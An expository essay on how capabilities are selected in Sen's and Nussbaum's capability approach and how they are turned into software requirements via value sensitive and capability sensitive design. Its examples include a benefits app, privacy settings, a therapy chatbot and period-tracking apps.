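According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen has never explained in detail how people should select capabilities. His test is whether a claim about which capabilities matter survives open discussion among people with adequate information, and he wants that discussion to cross national borders. He follows Adam Smith, who thought that we can judge our own sentiments only by viewing them from a certain distance, as other people would. Sen's examples of practices to examine this way are the stoning of adulterous women in Afghanistan under the Taliban and capital punishment in parts of the United States.

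Public discussion may simply confirm existing inequalities of power. Nussbaum thinks this is especially dangerous for women, because under many traditional conceptions of justice it was fair for them to have fewer rights to property and political participation. Robeyns criticizes Nussbaum's list but agrees that influential people can dominate a public process and that participants may have unequal information.

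Sen can reply that such a discussion does not meet his standard. A regime that imprisons dissidents cannot claim that its official values came from public reasoning, since it has silenced the people who disagree. This reply preserves Sen's principle but makes it hard to apply, because every actual discussion falls short to some degree. An evaluator who holds a workshop with twelve users of the benefits app cannot tell from Sen's work whether it was open enough. Other theorists have tried to develop workable procedures.

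Sen's procedure may also be less neutral than he intends. He rejects perfectionism, the view that some things are good for people whatever they think. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen relies on it anyway, because he treats deliberation as valuable without first asking whether people would choose it through deliberation. Someone who prefers to follow a religious authority might reasonably object to this. Nussbaum has such people in mind when she asks citizens to accept a short list for political purposes only, without agreeing that freedom is good in general.

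### Three readings of "reason to value"

Sen usually says that the capabilities that count are those people "have reason to value". Khader and Kosko (2019), in *'Reason to Value'*, distinguish three interpretations of this phrase, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. These interpretations can give different results for the same person. Suppose Joel tells an evaluator that he does not care about managing his own benefit claim, because his cousin does it for him.

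On the *procedural autonomy* reading, Joel has reason to value a capability if he himself has reasoned that it is valuable. The evaluator should find out whether he has thought about it. If he has, and still sees no value in being able to manage the claim, the evaluator leaves that capability off his list. This reading gives outsiders the least power over him, but his reasoning may have started from low expectations he formed over years of failing with forms.

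On the *process* reading, the capabilities that count are those Joel would value after proper reflection or public deliberation. The evaluator could let him try a version of the app that accepts spoken answers, introduce him to people who use it, and then ask him again. This reading allows that he may be mistaken now. But it gives a good deal of power to whoever designs the process, and even more if the process never takes place, because a designer can always say that users would agree if they thought about it properly.

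On the *perfectionist* reading, Joel has reason to value the capability because it is valuable, even if reflection would never convince him of that. An expert could put it on the list without asking him. That would protect someone who had given up hope, but the expert would have to argue that the capability is valuable, and Joel's disagreement would not count against that claim.

The process reading is closest to Sen's 2005 position that a capability's standing depends on whether it survives public scrutiny. On any of the three readings, Joel could still let his cousin handle the claim, because having a capability does not oblige him to use it. Including the capability by mistake would therefore do him little harm, unless the office took it as a reason to stop dealing with his cousin. But if the capability is wrongly left out, nobody may ever build the spoken version.

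### When a company fixes the list

Suppose a company runs the same messaging app in forty countries. Its designers let people form large groups, require everyone to use their legal name, and allow no appeal when the company closes an account. They may never have written a capability list, but they have made many of the choices it would contain. Where people arrange their work, schooling and politics through the app, those choices help determine whether a dissident can organise safely or a trader can recover a lost business.

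Claassen's defence of the philosopher does not cover this company. A philosopher's list has no effect until a legislature or court adopts it, whereas the company's rules take effect when it releases the software. If the designers had copied Nussbaum's ten capabilities, they might have good arguments for their choices but still no mandate to impose them. Nussbaum says that even rich countries trying to close gaps in health or education abroad should not bypass national democratic processes.

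The company could let each government specify the rules for its own country. That would help with matters such as which identity documents to accept, but it would be dangerous where a government could call the legal-name rule a local specification and use it to find its critics. Nussbaum's change of mind about free speech is a reason to be wary of such claims. Sen's test is more useful here because it gives weight to objections from dissidents and foreigners as well as officials. The company could publish its choices and reasons, invite challenges from users and affected non-users in all forty countries, and change the rules that do not survive those challenges.

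Public criticism may not change what a company does if it has no serious competitor. Nussbaum holds that governments must do more than avoid interfering with people's rights. She prefers India's constitution to the American one partly because lawyers have usually interpreted its rights as covering obstacles that private actors create. On that view, a government should step in when a company's design pushes people below a threshold. But the government would have authority only over its own territory, and it might itself be the problem.

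A company that correctly guesses what its users would have chosen still leaves them out of the decision. Sen imagines a woman, Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities then order her to go out, she does what she wanted, but they have violated her freedom by forcing her. Sen concludes that capabilities describe people's opportunities and cannot adequately capture whether a process is fair. An evaluator who measured only what the app's users can do would therefore miss that they had no say in its rules. The evaluation should record separately who chose the capabilities and whether anyone could contest the choice.

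The comparison with Natasha is weaker when people can easily leave, which Joel can't do because he has only one benefits office. A company that makes a recipe app doesn't need anyone's permission to decide what it will help people cook, because they can use another app or a book.

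## Procedures for choosing capabilities in a particular project

An evaluator with three months to report on the benefits app has to choose capabilities while Nussbaum and Sen still disagree. Nussbaum's ten capabilities are too general to settle whether talking with a clerk should count, and Sen gives no rules for the public discussion he wants. In *Choosing Dimensions*, Alkire (2008) suggests that their debate may have stopped too early. She found that most researchers who measure poverty never explain their choice of what to measure. Readers then can't tell whether a researcher is making a claim about what people value, following a convention, or using whatever data were available. Alkire says even one short paragraph of explanation would help.

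### What to settle before choosing

It helps to ask first why an item would be on the list. Alkire imagines a poor village whose people believe that good cricketers become more productive workers. A researcher might measure cricket skills to test that belief, or to find out whether the local school's cricket teaching has worked, but neither reason makes being bad at cricket a form of poverty. Similarly, the ability to photograph and upload a letter in the benefits app is worth measuring if failed uploads are holding up claims, but the capability that belongs on the list is managing one's own claim.

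The list itself also needs checking. For this, Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, offered five criteria:

1. Explicit formulation: the evaluator writes the list out, discusses it, and defends the claim that people have reason to value what is on it.
2. Methodological justification: the evaluator explains and defends the method that produced the list.
3. Sensitivity to context: the list suits the people and the situation under study.
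4. Different levels of generality: the evaluator draws up the list in at least two stages, beginning with an ideal list that ignores limits of data, money and politics, and only then cutting it down to what is feasible.
5. Exhaustion and non-reduction: the ideal list leaves out nothing important, and its items overlap very little.

The fourth criterion is probably the most useful for software. A team that starts from the app's logs will never list talking with a clerk, because the logs don't record it. If the team writes the ideal list first, that list will include the item, and removing it later will leave a visible gap that somebody may be able to fill when better data exist.

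Robeyns used the criteria to make a list for studying gender inequality in Western societies. The studies she surveyed showed women worse off than men on some dimensions, better off on a few and about level on others, with unclear results for the rest. A course page from Pomona College notes that her list is quite similar to Nussbaum's, although they disagree about method. So the choice of procedure may affect who can accept a list more than what is on it. The criteria test a list but do not supply candidates for it, and an evaluator could satisfy the first two by openly defending a bad list.

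### Where the candidates come from

Alkire identifies five ways in which researchers choose dimensions, often in combination. The quickest is to use whatever the existing data cover, which she accepts for testing a technique. In 2003, for example, the economists Bourguignon and Chakravarty used Brazilian figures on income and education to see whether a new poverty index gave reasonable results, not to say much about poverty in Brazil. If the results will guide decisions, she wants researchers to use a second method as well, because even excellent data may concern something nobody values.

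Researchers can also base assumptions about what people value, or should value, on their own experience or on a theory. The psychologists Ryan and Deci hold that well-being requires competence, autonomy and relatedness, so a researcher who agrees with them might start from those three. The team behind the Human Development Index assumed that people everywhere value survival, income and basic education. Critics were able to challenge this assumption because the team had stated it publicly. Alkire considers Nussbaum's list at least partly an assumption of this kind, since the public has debated it much less than human rights.

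Another source is a list that already has some public consensus, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Using such a list makes results comparable between places and saves time in an emergency, when nobody can organize a long discussion. However, the consensus may not include the people affected. The Sphere project, which the Red Cross and other aid organizations set up in 1997, produced minimum standards for disaster relief, but Alkire points out that the consensus was among those who deliver aid, not those who receive it.

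Alkire thinks continuing discussion among the people concerned is the ideal method when it works well. Villagers who work with the Pakistani organization Sungi analyse their own situation over six to twelve months, then spend a day or two reviewing the results and choosing priorities for a village plan. If men and women meet separately, each group chooses its own priorities and the two negotiate a compromise. Few software teams would spend a year on this before writing any code. The results are also hard to compare, because another village, or the same village five years later, may choose different priorities.

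The remaining method is to infer what people value from surveys, their behaviour or psychological research. Alkire objects that this treats people as objects of study, who may have no chance to challenge conclusions they disagree with. She would rather bring such evidence into a discussion, though it may have to replace discussion where conflict is too deep for people to talk directly.

### How the methods fail

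Morten Byskov found at least 14 methods for choosing capabilities in the literature, including deductive reasoning, an overlapping consensus and the use of human rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sorts the methods into four families. Ad hoc methods rest on practical considerations. Foundational methods derive the list from some ultimate value or principle. Procedural methods use open-ended research or deliberation, and mixed methods combine two or more foundational or procedural ones. The classification is helpful because it gives an evaluator more options than siding with Nussbaum or Sen. *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities* calls that choice counterproductive for anyone trying to apply the approach.

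Ad hoc selection takes very little effort and keeps a project from planning measurements it can't carry out. It fails by producing a list that mirrors the available data. For the benefits app, the supplier has completion times, error rates and star ratings, so the list might consist of being able to claim quickly, without mistakes and with satisfaction, and omit keeping one's income private from relatives. An evaluator can check for this by writing the source of the data beside each item. If every item on the ideal list already has a figure, the items were probably chosen to fit the data.

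A foundational method protects capabilities that are unpopular or inconvenient, or that people have stopped hoping for. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), for instance, starts from Nussbaum's ten capabilities and interprets her as allowing additions but no removals. A team that followed this rule could not drop control over one's environment, even if its users had never asked for a way to appeal decisions. However, the team needs a philosophical argument that other people can accept, and it may have trouble explaining to users why their views don't settle the matter. One sign of failure is that the team produces the same list for a payroll program and a dating app. Another is that nothing users say could change the list.

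Procedural methods protect against the designers' own assumptions and give the people affected some say. They take time and skilled facilitators, and Alkire warns that local elites can take them over. In a software project, the elite may be people who are comfortable in meetings. Suppose the council invites users of the benefits app to a workshop by email, on a weekday afternoon. Joel can't read the invitation. Most of those who come have managed to claim, and they ask for a faster login and a way to save drafts. These are reasonable requests, but the list will omit what would have helped people who gave up. The evaluator can compare the attendees with the people in the office's records of abandoned claims, and seek out those who are missing if the two groups differ.

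A survey can reach people who would never attend a workshop. To choose capabilities from the answers, some researchers let a statistical technique "decide", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. The usual technique is factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying factor. It can only group answers to questions that were asked, so a survey with ten questions about speed and none about appeals may well produce a speed factor but cannot produce an appeals factor. Adding a question about appeals might not be enough, because factor analysis would miss a deprivation that all the users share. If nobody can appeal, everyone gives the same answer, and an answer that never varies can't correlate with any other.

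Combining methods guards against the blind spots of any single method, but requires roughly the resources of all of them together. It also requires a rule for settling disagreements between stages, because otherwise the result of the last stage tends to prevail. For example, at a workshop users might add talking with a clerk to the list, and managers might remove it at the next meeting because the counter is expensive. If the final list is the same as the one the team had before consulting anybody, the consultation may have confirmed the team's view, but more likely it had no influence.

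### Cards for designers and users

In *Introducing the Capability Approach in Innovation Projects*, Steen, van Genabeek and van der Klauw describe a workshop method they tried at TNO, the Dutch research organization where they work. The method uses cards based mainly on Nussbaum's list, plus blank cards for anything the list lacks. It has five steps, each taking five to ten minutes.

The team first describes the improvement it wants in the lives of a particular group, as a practical situation. For the benefits app, this might be that people who can't read get their money without asking a relative. The team then picks the capabilities those people would need, lays the cards on a table and draws arrows from capabilities to the others they are supposed to help bring about. Next, it works out what has to change in the organizations involved, such as the benefits office. It doesn't discuss what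 the project itself should deliver until the fourth step. It ends by summarizing the chain in reverse. For the app, the summary might be that a form that accepts spoken answers will help the office take claims from people who can't read, so that they can manage their own money.

Steen and colleagues ran five workshops of three people each, followed by three interviews, mostly about health and employment programmes. The participants said the cards helped them talk across disciplines and remember that a product is only a means. The arrows also showed something surprising for programmes about healthy living: participants in two workshops treated bodily and mental health as means to something else, such as happiness or taking part in society. In another workshop, health dropped out altogether.

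This is good evidence that the cards make professionals state their assumptions. The participants were managers, researchers and business developers from TNO, so their responses are not evidence of what the public values. There was also no comparison with an ordinary planning meeting of the same length, which might have had some of the same benefits.

An evaluator could also give users 20 cards, each naming a capability, and ask each person to pick six and rank them. This would force people to say what matters most to them, but the evaluator would still have to ask why they left the other cards out. Someone may pass over safety because they don't value it, because they already feel safe, or because they didn't understand the card, and only the first would be a reason to take safety off the list.

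### An interview kit from Delft

Interviews leave more room for such questions. *Using the Capability Approach to Detect Design Opportunities* (Mink, van der Marel and colleagues, 2015) presents an interview kit based on Sen's approach, built because existing design toolkits explained how to interview poor people but not what to ask them about. The researchers collected published lists of capabilities, including Nussbaum's, removed the duplicates and grouped the rest into 13 categories, such as nutrition, mobility, friends and self-determination. Each category has "ideal" questions, which state what the interviewer wants to know, and easier "sensitizing" questions to start the conversation.

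The interviewer begins by asking for consent and showing photographs from their own life. The participant then maps an ordinary day on a timeline. Next, the two go through the categories, using cards and drawings to record how things are and what the participant hopes for. Finally, the participant sorts the categories into four levels on a sheet, from very important to not important, and receives a small gift.

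Mink and colleagues tried the kit in 2012 on the Philips Chulha, a clay cooking stove designed for rural India. Van der Marel, then a master's student, interviewed 31 users in four villages through an interpreter. When he asked what the stove had changed, most people said it had changed nothing, and most wanted no improvements. He learned more by asking about specific categories. When discussing nutrition, people mentioned that their old pots didn't fit the holes in the stove and that rain sometimes came in through the chimney. Questions about safety and leisure revealed that the fuel compartment was larger than necessary, so some households were burning more wood than before. Some people also left the second hole uncovered, which let smoke into the house.

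A general question about the benefits app could fail in the same way. Joel might say the app has changed nothing, since his cousin files his claims. If the interviewer then asks about his family, he may mention that his cousin now knows exactly how much money he has.

The trial also shows how items disappear from a list. On local advice, van der Marel dropped questions about affection, choice of partner, happiness, having children and life expectancy as offensive or taboo. He couldn't ask about politics or housing because of a conflict between the villagers and the government. Recruitment was harder because of a recent prophecy that a close relative would die when a stranger crossed the doorstep. The interpreter rushed some interviews and made up some answers. The stove's installers introduced the study in each village, which may have made people reluctant to criticize the stove. An evaluator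 who gets no answers about politics in such conditions should write "not asked" beside it on the ideal list rather than conclude that villagers don't care about it.

Another weakness is that nearly every category is worded as a feeling, such as the feeling of having enough food or enough access to knowledge. People who have adapted to having little may still report that feeling, the problem that led Sen to distrust satisfaction. Mink and colleagues found that achieved functionings were the easiest to identify, and they advise checking the answers with other methods. In the stove study, a local doctor supplied health statistics that the interviews could not provide.

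### Two lists for one privacy tool

The choice of procedure can matter a great deal for privacy software. In *From Utility to Capability*, Das Chowdhury, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2022) propose the capability approach as the foundation for privacy-enhancing technologies, such as tools for browsing anonymously. They object that researchers judge these tools mainly by whether people find them easy to use and adopt them. They focus instead on the functioning of living a private life, which someone under an oppressive regime may be unable to achieve with a tool that works well in a liberal society.

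Das Chowdhury and colleagues want a list of "basic capabilities", Sen's term for the ability to achieve certain crucial functionings up to a minimally adequate level. One of their examples is being able to claim state benefits without unauthorized disclosure of one's information. They deliberately leave the list incomplete, since a full list would assume that everyone needs the same protections. They ask whether an existing classification of privacy harms would be enough or whether a list should emerge from wider participation, which they favour. Their proposal is a research agenda, so nobody has yet tested either route on a real tool.

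One example is the social media advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which tells people to think about what they post and to check that their privacy options limit who can see it. This assumes that people can find the options, understand them and trust them. A British judge set a lower standard in 2019, when ruling on whether a person had the capacity to make decisions about using the internet. The person did not need to understand in detail how privacy settings work, but should know that they exist and be able to decide, with support, whether to use them. Managing the settings alone and deciding with support whether to use them are different capabilities, and a list could include either.

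Suppose, then, that two teams evaluate the same privacy settings page on a social network. The first team starts from the legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy, which Das Chowdhury and colleagues use as their illustration. It groups harmful activities into collecting information, processing it, disseminating it and invading people's lives. The team turns each harm into the capability to avoid it. The second team holds workshops with refugees, with couples in which one partner has memory problems, and with teenagers from poor families. The results might look like this:

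| Capability | List from Solove's harms | List from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who sees a post | Yes | Yes |
| Avoiding unwanted contact | Yes | Yes |
| Taking part without the company inferring one's health or politics | Yes | No |
| Getting a partner's help with the settings while keeping the final say | No | Yes |
| Joining in without having to lie about who one is | No | Yes |

The workshops miss the inferences because users can't see them being made. The taxonomy misses the last two items because it starts from what other people do with information, so it barely covers the help someone needs or the lies they tell to protect themselves. Both omissions affect how a page is judged. A page that blocked all profiling by default but had forty switches labelled in legal English would do well on the first list and badly on the second. A simple page with a helper mode, on a network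 that profiled everyone, would do the opposite.

The two teams could combine their methods by putting Solove's harms on cards, explaining with examples what a company can infer from posts, and leaving some cards blank. If the participants still rejected an item, the teams could keep it on the list and report the disagreement. Das Chowdhury and colleagues want people without a conflict of interest to recommend privacy protections, which would rule out letting a social network that makes its money from the data run the session.

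## Turning capabilities into software requirements

Before programmers can support a capability such as "joining in without having to lie about who one is", someone has to turn it into requirements. These are statements of what the software must do that are specific enough to check, such as letting people post under a name they choose. Value sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s, is a well-known method for turning human values into requirements for technology. The philosopher Naomi Jacobs has combined it with Nussbaum's list.

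### The three investigations of value sensitive design

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as something a person or group considers important in life. They ask designers to carry out three kinds of investigation repeatedly, using the results of each to revise the others.

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. The people affected include direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. In an empirical investigation, designers use interviews, surveys, experiments or records to find out how people understand and rank the values, and whether they act as they say they do. In a technical investigation, designers examine how the technology's existing features help or hinder the values, or create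 new features to support them.

Friedman and her co-workers tried this on cookies, the small files that websites store in a person's browser. They first analysed informed consent, which they took to require accurate information, understanding, freedom from coercion, competence, and a clear chance to agree or decline. They then examined how two browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, had changed between 1995 and 1999. Both had improved, but by default they still accepted every cookie without telling the user. The team modified another browser, Mozilla, to list each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived and let the user click on an entry to manage it. Their evaluations during the project led them to add another condition, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent may start answering without thinking.

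### Two complaints

The cookie team got from a value to working software, but other teams have had little guidance on how to do the same. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied VSD to AI. Most of the technical investigations involved "translating" values into requirements, but few followed a defined method. Although repetition is supposed to be central to VSD, only one of the 37 studies reported repeating any stage. Some teams may have done more than they wrote down, but if a team doesn't explain how it got from autonomy to a particular settings menu, others can't check its reasoning.

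The philosopher Noemi Manders-Huits complained in 2010 that VSD also lacks an ethical theory. Its founders offer a list of values as a starting point, including privacy, trust and calmness, but deliberately don't commit to a theory of which values count or why. Manders-Huits argued that designers then have no principled way to trade one value against another. They also risk concluding that people ought to value something merely because they do, which philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. Friedman and colleagues also warn against this inference, but they don't say what should replace it. If most people interviewed about the benefits app want a faster login, VSD gives the team no reason to put Joel's need for spoken answers first.

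### Nussbaum's list and the capability hierarchy

Jacobs's *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020) responds to both complaints. Her capability sensitive design (CSD) keeps the three investigations but starts from Nussbaum's ten capabilities. (Oosterlaken had already used the name more broadly.) Since everyone is entitled to a threshold level of each capability, the team has a reason to help Joel no matter how many people share his problem. Starting from a published theory also makes the designers' moral commitments explicit, so others can challenge them.

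The team and stakeholders decide together which capabilities matter for the project and what each one means in that context. Interviews can change the list, as they did when Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit used Nussbaum's capabilities to study disadvantage. But the team doesn't have to accept a view just because many people hold it.

The team then looks for the relevant conversion factors. Jacobs argues that a design may be unjust if it fails to bring some of the people it is meant for up to the threshold. A bicycle for children aged four to six deliberately excludes everyone else, which is harmless. A soap dispenser in a public restroom is meant for everybody, but one dispenser's sensor could not detect darker skin. A company could evade this test by declaring that its product was never meant for the people it fails. A benefits office can't do that because it doesn't choose who is entitled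 to claim.

Jacobs derives requirements from capabilities using a capability hierarchy, adapted from the "values hierarchy" that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel devised for VSD. The top level is a capability, which is worth having but too abstract to act on. The second level consists of norms, which state what should be the case in this setting, and the third consists of design requirements. The team moves down the hierarchy by "specification", which means adding facts about the setting until the general aim becomes definite. In the other direction, each requirement exists "for the sake of" a norm, and each norm for the sake of a capability. The norms must be an appropriate response to the capability and, together, a sufficient one.

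A team could use the hierarchy without Nussbaum's list, as van de Poel intended. Applying the hierarchy still requires judgement, since two teams could derive different requirements from the same capability. But each team would have to write down every step, so a critic could say which step was wrong.

### A therapy chatbot, on paper

Jacobs demonstrates the method on an imaginary chatbot for people with depression, anxiety disorders or dysfunctional thinking. Like Woebot and Wysa, two real products she discusses, it would use cognitive behavioural therapy, which tries to change unhelpful thoughts, emotions and behaviour. The case for such software rests partly on a shortage of professionals. According to figures Jacobs cites, over half the world's countries have only one psychiatrist per 100,000 people.

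She begins with the worries that people might confide in chatbots instead of friends and that only the rich might still have access to human therapists. She selects six capabilities from Nussbaum's list: health, emotions, affiliation, play, practical reason and control over one's environment. The direct stakeholders are people with mental health difficulties who are willing to use a chatbot. Indirect stakeholders include their families and friends, psychologists and psychiatrists, policymakers, insurers who want to cut costs and employers who want to reduce sick leave.

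For the direct stakeholders, Jacobs identifies these conversion factors:

| Type | What affects how much a person can get out of the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Personal | The type and severity of their illness; whether they can put troubling thoughts into writing; whether they can use a phone or computer well enough |
| Social | Whether they feel able to speak honestly, even to a machine; stigma; whether they have relatives, friends or carers to rely on; whether people discount what they say because of their illness, gender, race, class or age |
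| Environmental | Whether they can get online somewhere comfortable and private |

In a real project, the team would check these factors in interviews or focus groups, build a prototype, test it with stakeholders and revise it. Jacobs goes straight to the hierarchy. One complete branch runs as follows:

| Level | Content | Link to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Having meaningful and respectful relationships with other people | |
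| Norm | A person should be able to have confidential conversations | People with mental health problems often have nobody they can talk to about their thoughts and emotions |
| Design requirement | End-to-end encryption, so that only the user can read the conversation | Other people's access to the data would make the conversation less confidential |

A second norm under the same capability is that people should be able to talk about their thoughts and emotions and have someone listen. Jacobs derives two requirements from it. The chatbot should send short daily check-ins that encourage people to write, and a user who types "SOS" should be able to reach a human professional.

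The encryption requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because a chatbot that runs on a company's servers normally has to read a message to answer it. Encrypting the message on its way there would not hide it from the company. The developers might have to run the chatbot on the user's phone instead, which could exclude people with older phones. The team would then have to add this to the conversion factors, which shows why the three investigations need repeating.

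The requirements leave out some of the earlier findings. Jacobs notes that some people can't easily put their feelings into writing, but the daily check-in asks them to write. One of her examples of access to a human is Wysa's coaching plan, which costs extra. A chatbot that copied it would bring back the worry that only the rich will have human help. A team could catch such omissions by listing each conversion factor beside the requirement that deals with it and looking for factors without one.

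A team using standard VSD could easily have started from privacy and arrived at encryption. It could also have asked who would be unable to use the chatbot, because "universal usability" is on the founders' list of values. But none of the 37 studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed addressed that value, so a VSD team would be more likely to overlook people who can't write about their feelings or have no private place to talk. If it did notice them, it would have no theory to explain why failing them is unjust as well as bad for sales.

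But the chatbot case is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence that the method works. Jacobs didn't build the chatbot, interview its stakeholders or compare her results with those of a team using VSD. For her doctoral thesis, she interviewed nine design experts about the strengths and weaknesses of CSD, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *How ‘ethics by design’ could remedy the concerns arising from behavior change* (2021). Their opinions may help improve the method, but the interviews didn't test it either. Field evidence has to come from projects such as an app for newcomers to Canada.

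### When requirements conflict

Affiliation and health lead to conflicting requirements for the same chatbot. Affiliation requires that nobody but the user read the conversations, while health requires that qualified professionals monitor them so that they can help in a crisis. Nussbaum rejects trade-offs between her ten capabilities, and says that when a society can't secure them all, what to do next is a purely practical question. So her theory doesn't settle which design to use. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (2022) finds a similar gap in a care-ethics version of VSD, which seems to assume that a moral framework and enough detail about the context will resolve any conflict.

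Jacobs advises looking for a design that serves both capabilities. She suggests keeping the encryption and adding a red panic button that calls a professional. Alternatively, users could name an emergency contact, or take a test at the start that directs people with severe problems to human care. She would prototype these options to see which works best.

These suggestions are sensible, but each leaves some of the conflict in place. Someone in a crisis may not press the button. The emergency contact is useful only if the system can tell that the user is in danger, so some program or person has to examine what the user writes. A test on the first day won't detect someone getting worse in the third month. The team may still have to decide how much confidentiality to give up for how much safety.

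People can also disagree about what a single capability means. The chatbot's designers might understand health as being able to pursue one's most important goals, while doctors understand it as the absence of disease. The designers would then build something that helps people live with depression, and the doctors would want something that cures it. Jacobs proposes that they spell out together who should do what, for whom, when and by what means. They may agree on these requirements without ever settling the definition.

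### Period trackers and a wrong diagnosis

*Ethical perspectives on femtech* (Jacobs and Evers, 2023) applies CSD to apps for tracking periods, fertility and pregnancy. It matches three common criticisms of these apps to three of Nussbaum's capabilities.

Jacobs and Evers connect unreliable medical information with the capability for good health. Their main example is Natural Cycles, a contraceptive app that predicts fertile days from a woman's temperature and cycle. About 1 in 100 women became pregnant in a year with perfect use, and 6.9 in 100 with typical use. The company based its claims of accuracy on perfect use, which requires a temperature reading at the same time every day. The gap between the two rates shows how much self-discipline matters as a conversion factor. In 2018, a Stockholm hospital reported that 37 women who sought abortions over four months had been relying on the app,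 but this can't establish how well the app works without the number of women using it. Jacobs and Evers propose, as one norm, that the app should give probabilities, for instance of ovulation, instead of a plain yes or no.

They connect privacy with bodily integrity, because these apps ask about sex, discharge and missed periods, and many share the answers with other companies. Some users can't follow a complicated privacy policy. Others live where abortion is illegal and fear that the authorities will demand their data. The relevant norm is that the app should explain clearly how it uses personal information. An explanation would help a user decide whether to trust the app, but it wouldn't protect her data from a court order. To protect it, the developers would have to avoid storing it where the company can read it.

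The last criticism is that the apps are built for young, fertile, heterosexual women. The writer Maggie Delano could not remove the "fertile window" from her calendar in the app Clue, although her partner was a woman. Jacobs and Evers connect this with control over one's environment, which they broaden to include control over one's body and data, and others' respect for one's experience. They suggest that the app sometimes ask users for their own thoughts or predictions, and that its makers use the answers to find out what needs changing.

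Jacobs and Evers took the problems from existing criticism and then chose capabilities to fit them, so their case isn't evidence that starting from Nussbaum's list would have revealed the problems. They say that the method had not yet been applied in practice, and that some of the problems come from business models that no redesign will fix.

In *Creating Digital Health Technology for Gender Equity*, Jacobs (2025) extends the argument to diagnosis. She cites a test in which Babylon, a British health app, told a 59-year-old woman who smoked and had symptoms of a heart attack that she might have depression or a panic attack, but warned a man with the same details of a possible heart attack. Jacobs also invents a patient, Dewi, a woman in her thirties with Indonesian roots who has fevers, tiredness and red spots on her face and neck. Her doctor's software diagnoses severe flu, but she has lupus,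 an autoimmune disease that occurs mostly in women, particularly Asian and black women.

Jacobs concentrates on digital literacy and education, which affect how well a patient can question a diagnosis. She suggests a chatbot that helps patients prepare questions for their doctor, and pictures that explain the result. These might help Dewi get a second opinion, but the software would still be wrong about the next patient like her. Jacobs mentions a study of a model that predicted kidney injury and performed much worse for women, who made up only 6.4 per cent of its initial data. A team that looks for conversion factors can end up helping patients cope with a bad tool when the team should be fixing it. For Dewi, the most important requirement would be that the developers test the software's accuracy separately for women of different ethnic backgrounds before any doctor relies on it.

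### Offering an option or steering people to use it

Because a capability is an opportunity, Jacobs wants the therapy chatbot to leave people free to ignore it. But chatbots like this one also try to change what people do. Woebot, for instance, sent users funny animated pictures when they answered a question correctly. A chatbot that noticed someone was often sad in the afternoon could time its reminders accordingly. Jacobs accepts such steering on three conditions:

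- It doesn't block the person's other options or make them significantly harder to take.
- The person knows that the software is deliberately influencing them, and how.
- The influence is in the person's best interests and fits their own goals.

The afternoon reminder could meet these conditions if the chatbot explained the timing and let the user turn it off with one tap. It would fail if the company's real aim was to raise its usage figures. The last condition is the hardest to apply because people may not want what is good for them, as when someone who wants to be left alone is the one who most needs a message.

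Defaults are harder for designers to avoid than reminders, since some setting has to apply until the user changes it. The browsers that accepted every cookie failed on awareness, because new users didn't know it was happening. Internet Explorer also burdened people by making them decline third-party cookies one at a time. But if browsers had asked about every cookie, people would have stopped paying attention to the question. If the chatbot's reminders are off by default, someone with severe depression may never open the settings to turn them on, even though that default might seem to respect choice. The chatbot should probably ask users at the start whether they want reminders, with neither answer already selected, and ask again a few weeks later.

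Nussbaum sometimes allows governments to promote a functioning itself. They may require children to go to school, because the children's later capabilities depend on it. Guardians may have to choose for people whose cognitive impairments prevent them from choosing. She also thinks governments should treat people with dignity rather than offer dignity as an option they could decline. She is more willing to promote a functioning directly when many other capabilities depend on it, as they do on health, as long as doing so respects people's choices.

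By this standard, a school's reading app could make practice compulsory, and a benefits app should not make polite letters an optional setting. An adult with depression is a harder case. Health is important enough to justify sending reminders, but not reminders that the user can't turn off, unless the illness has taken away their ability to decide. Nussbaum's exceptions are also meant for governments, which have much more authority over citizens than a company that sells an app has over its customers.

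### Public reasoning instead of a list

Jacobs's example starts after somebody has decided to build a chatbot. Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, focus more on who makes such decisions. They propose combining VSD with Sen's public reasoning, and object that Nussbaum's list is paternalistic and too rigid.

Cenci and Cawthorne studied a drone that the organization WeRobotics flew between the city of Pucallpa and the remote village of Masisea in the Peruvian Amazon. It carried medical supplies and blood samples, and could reduce the wait for a diagnosis from as much as 28 hours to a few. They inferred the project's values from WeRobotics' own statements, which drew on the United Nations' development goals. They then redesigned the drone on paper, ranking health first, economic benefits second and the environment third. An internal combustion engine would make the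 drone twice as fast as the electric version, but more polluting. So even one organization's values conflicted, and the ranking that resolved the conflict had to come from outside VSD.

The local people had no say in either version. A drone service could cost boat operators their income, and residents might have preferred a road or a bridge. Cenci and Cawthorne therefore want VSD to begin with workshops in which residents, local businesses, public authorities and engineers discuss their values and agree on how to rank them. The engineers could say immediately if an idea wasn't feasible.

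Jacobs replies that Nussbaum's capabilities are abstract enough for stakeholders to specify, but leaves a full comparison for later work. Cenci and Cawthorne's approach is better for the drone, because a drone and a bridge could both serve health and control over one's environment, and choosing those capabilities from a list wouldn't settle which to build. The people who will live with the result have a strong claim to make that decision.

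Cenci and Cawthorne expect too much of the workshops, though. They say shared values emerge "naturally" from face-to-face discussion, and that this avoids the naturalistic fallacy. But a group's agreement is still a fact about what its members value, and it depends on who comes. Joel, for example, couldn't read the invitation to the benefits app workshop. For the therapy chatbot, the people with the most to gain might not speak at all because of stigma. A list of capabilities gives the team a reason to look for these people and to raise subjects nobody mentions.

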